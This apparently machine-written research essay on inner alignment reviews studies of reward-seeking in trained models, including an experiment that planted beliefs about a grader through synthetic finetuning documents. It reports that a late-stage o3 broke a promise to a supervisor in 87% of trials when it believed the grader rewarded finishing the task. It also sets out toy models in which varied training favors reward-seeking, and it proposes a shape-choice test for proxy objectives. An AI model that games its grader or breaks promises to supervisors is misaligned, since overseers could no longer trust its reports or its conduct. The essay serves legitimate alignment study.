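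Doing what the grader rewards and doing what the developers want usually lead to the same behavior, just as red things and doors coincide in the training mazes. Langosco and colleagues could separate two such goals by moving the coin in a few training levels. That may not work here, because a model that can infer what the grader rewards will score well in every training environment, so Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs instead.

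1. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite.
2. They finetuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each one used the first style.

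If G stands for the grader, D for the other party, f for the first style and ¬f for its opposite, the measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

where R is how often the model uses f. A positive difference means that it tends to side with the grader.

A second party with an opposing preference is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. Likewise, without an opposing preference from users, a model that writes code to suit the grader might be assuming that users want the same thing.

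Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations. They then examined OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences among the other parties changed much less.

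They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early model and by about 68 in the late one. This is good evidence that the late model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. But the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 result could depend on the particular training run, and differences between the two experiments could also explain the disagreement.

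Højmark and colleagues reach the third degree of adoption because they test the model against a rival objective they specified in advance. Their experiment also resembles the retargetability test from the forum discussion, since replacing the belief about the grader redirects the model's behavior.

They cite Hubinger and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues for the problem, but they take their method from research on changing a model's beliefs by finetuning, not from in-context learning theory. They avoid stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested. The effect of the prompt, which in-context learning theorists study, would have been a source of error in this experiment.

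### Varied training and general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies why such tendencies spread during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They want to use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

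One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, puts this forward as a hypothesis and explains the reasoning with a toy model. In each attempt at a task, a model either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. In the simplest version of such a model, the share p of attempts that involve reasoning about reward changes at a rate proportional to

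p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is the average reward of those attempts and r₂ is that of the others. Each approach also improves with practice. If practice at reasoning about reward carries over between environments better than the local skills do, adding environments helps it more. It can then win even if it was very rare at the beginning.

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model has the same logic. In it, each of N situations receives (P − f(x))/N + x units of optimization. Suppose the total, P, is 100 units, and x units of general ability use up x² of them. With two situations, the best x is 1, which leaves 99 units for policies tailored to individual situations. With ten situations, the best x is 5, which leaves 75. With 20 or more, it is 10, which leaves none.

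The regression transformers of Raventós and colleagues likewise moved toward a general method when they trained on more hidden rules, which was welcome because that method was the intended one. A commenter on *Physics of RL* says that arithmetic probably also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If the toy model is right, varied training favors general strategies, whether or not they are intended.

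That would help explain why variety fixed the coin game but may not prevent reward-seeking. "Do what earns reward" works in every training environment by definition, so adding environments cannot expose it. The forum post does not draw on in-context learning theory, although testing the general claim about variety on regression transformers would take little compute.

### A test with two tied objectives

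None of the studies in this section trains an in-context learner on tasks where two objectives agree and then tests it where they differ. Regression would be an easy place to start. When the labels contain no noise, the correct rule makes the squared error, absolute error and largest single error all zero, so a model trained only on such prompts could be minimizing any of the three. Contradictory examples, such as the earlier labels 1, 2 and 9, would distinguish between them.

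A single false label can make least squares give any answer, but Anwar and colleagues generally had to change several labels to control their eight-layer transformers' answers. This hints that the transformers may not be using least squares. An obvious next step would be to compare their answers with the predictions obtained by minimizing other losses.

That experiment could not fully determine the model's objective, because a model that merely tolerates an occasional bad label might also ignore the 9.

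Fixing one input coordinate at zero during training is the simplest way to let a model learn a proxy, but it leaves the weights that read that coordinate untrained, because changing them has no effect on the output. Apart from any weight decay, these weights keep their random starting values, so a test with nonzero inputs there would mostly measure the effect of those random values.

A better design would let the model choose actions and record two signals that always agree in training.

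1. Each prompt contains 20 rounds. In every round, the model chooses a circle or a square, and the record then shows two numbers, r and s.
2. In training, one shape pays 1 with a probability of 0.8 and the other with a probability of 0.2. The better shape changes at random between prompts, so the model has to learn it from the record. The two numbers are always equal, but the researchers compute the training reward from r alone.
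3. In the test, the weights stay fixed. One shape now pays only in r and the other only in s, and the shapes swap roles in half of the prompts.

The base objective is unambiguous because r is the only number in its formula, but nothing in the training data distinguishes r from s. This is a small version of the lamp and button example. The main evidence would be how the model's choices change as the record gets longer.

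| Choices as the record grows | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| More and more for the shape that pays in r | The inner process pursues the base objective |
| More and more for the shape that pays in s | The inner process competently pursues a proxy |
| No clear preference, but the model avoids a shape that pays in neither | The inner process values both signals |
| No clear preference, even against a shape that pays in neither | The model has lost its skill on these prompts |

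The last two rows require extra prompts in which one shape earns no reward. Without them, a model with mixed goals would look the same as a confused one.

The researchers could also measure the mixture. Suppose that the inner process maximizes a·r + b·s, that one shape pays in r with a probability of 0.9, and that the other pays in s with a probability of q. The model should switch shapes when

q = 0.9a/b.

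If it switches at q = 0.45, it values s twice as much as r.

An equal mixture would not be surprising, since two signals that are always identical give the model no reason to prefer either. It would be more informative to make s easier to use, for example by showing r one round later. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Its results suggest that salient features are an important influence, so an in-context learner might also favor the more noticeable signal. Researchers should repeat the training with many sets of starting weights, because the larger regression transformers differed so much. They could then separate the signals in 2 percent of the training prompts and see whether the proxy disappears, as it largely did in the coin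 game.

If the model preferred s, theorists would have a small network with a wrong inner objective and could look for the part that reads it. A preference for r would be less informative, because a different signal or a larger model might still produce a mismatch.

### Whether the mechanism had to come first

Researchers on in-context learning can argue that they had to understand the mechanism before anyone could ask about its objective, and the history partly supports them. Researchers studying induction heads were motivated by safety and found no optimizer, while those who asked how transformers fit lines found one. Knowing the mechanism later let Anwar and colleagues derive their exact attacks from the formula for a single gradient step. Researchers who tried to compare a regression transformer's mesa-objective with its training loss in 2021 would have had no formula for the mesa-objective.

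But a behavioral test doesn't need that formula. Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent ignored its coin, and Højmark and colleagues measured the grader's influence, both without finding what in the network was responsible. The argument about order is also weaker after 2023, because by then theorists had an exact formula for a single trained layer.

The other answer is that the alignment framing would have led researchers to run tests they skipped. The evidence is mixed, because several of these projects had a safety motive and still did not test a rival objective. The motive mattered most when it led researchers to cases where two explanations predict different behavior. In regression, a concern with security led them to such cases, but a statistician interested in outliers might have run much the same experiment.

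Even so, the results of the attacks suggest that asking the inner-alignment question earlier could have helped in-context learning researchers find out which algorithm their models run. They had spent years debating whether transformers run gradient descent, Newton's method or least squares, often by comparing accuracy on ordinary prompts, where good algorithms give similar answers. Researchers who ask the inner-alignment question look for prompts where those answers differ, which might help identify the algorithm even if every model turns out to have the right objective.
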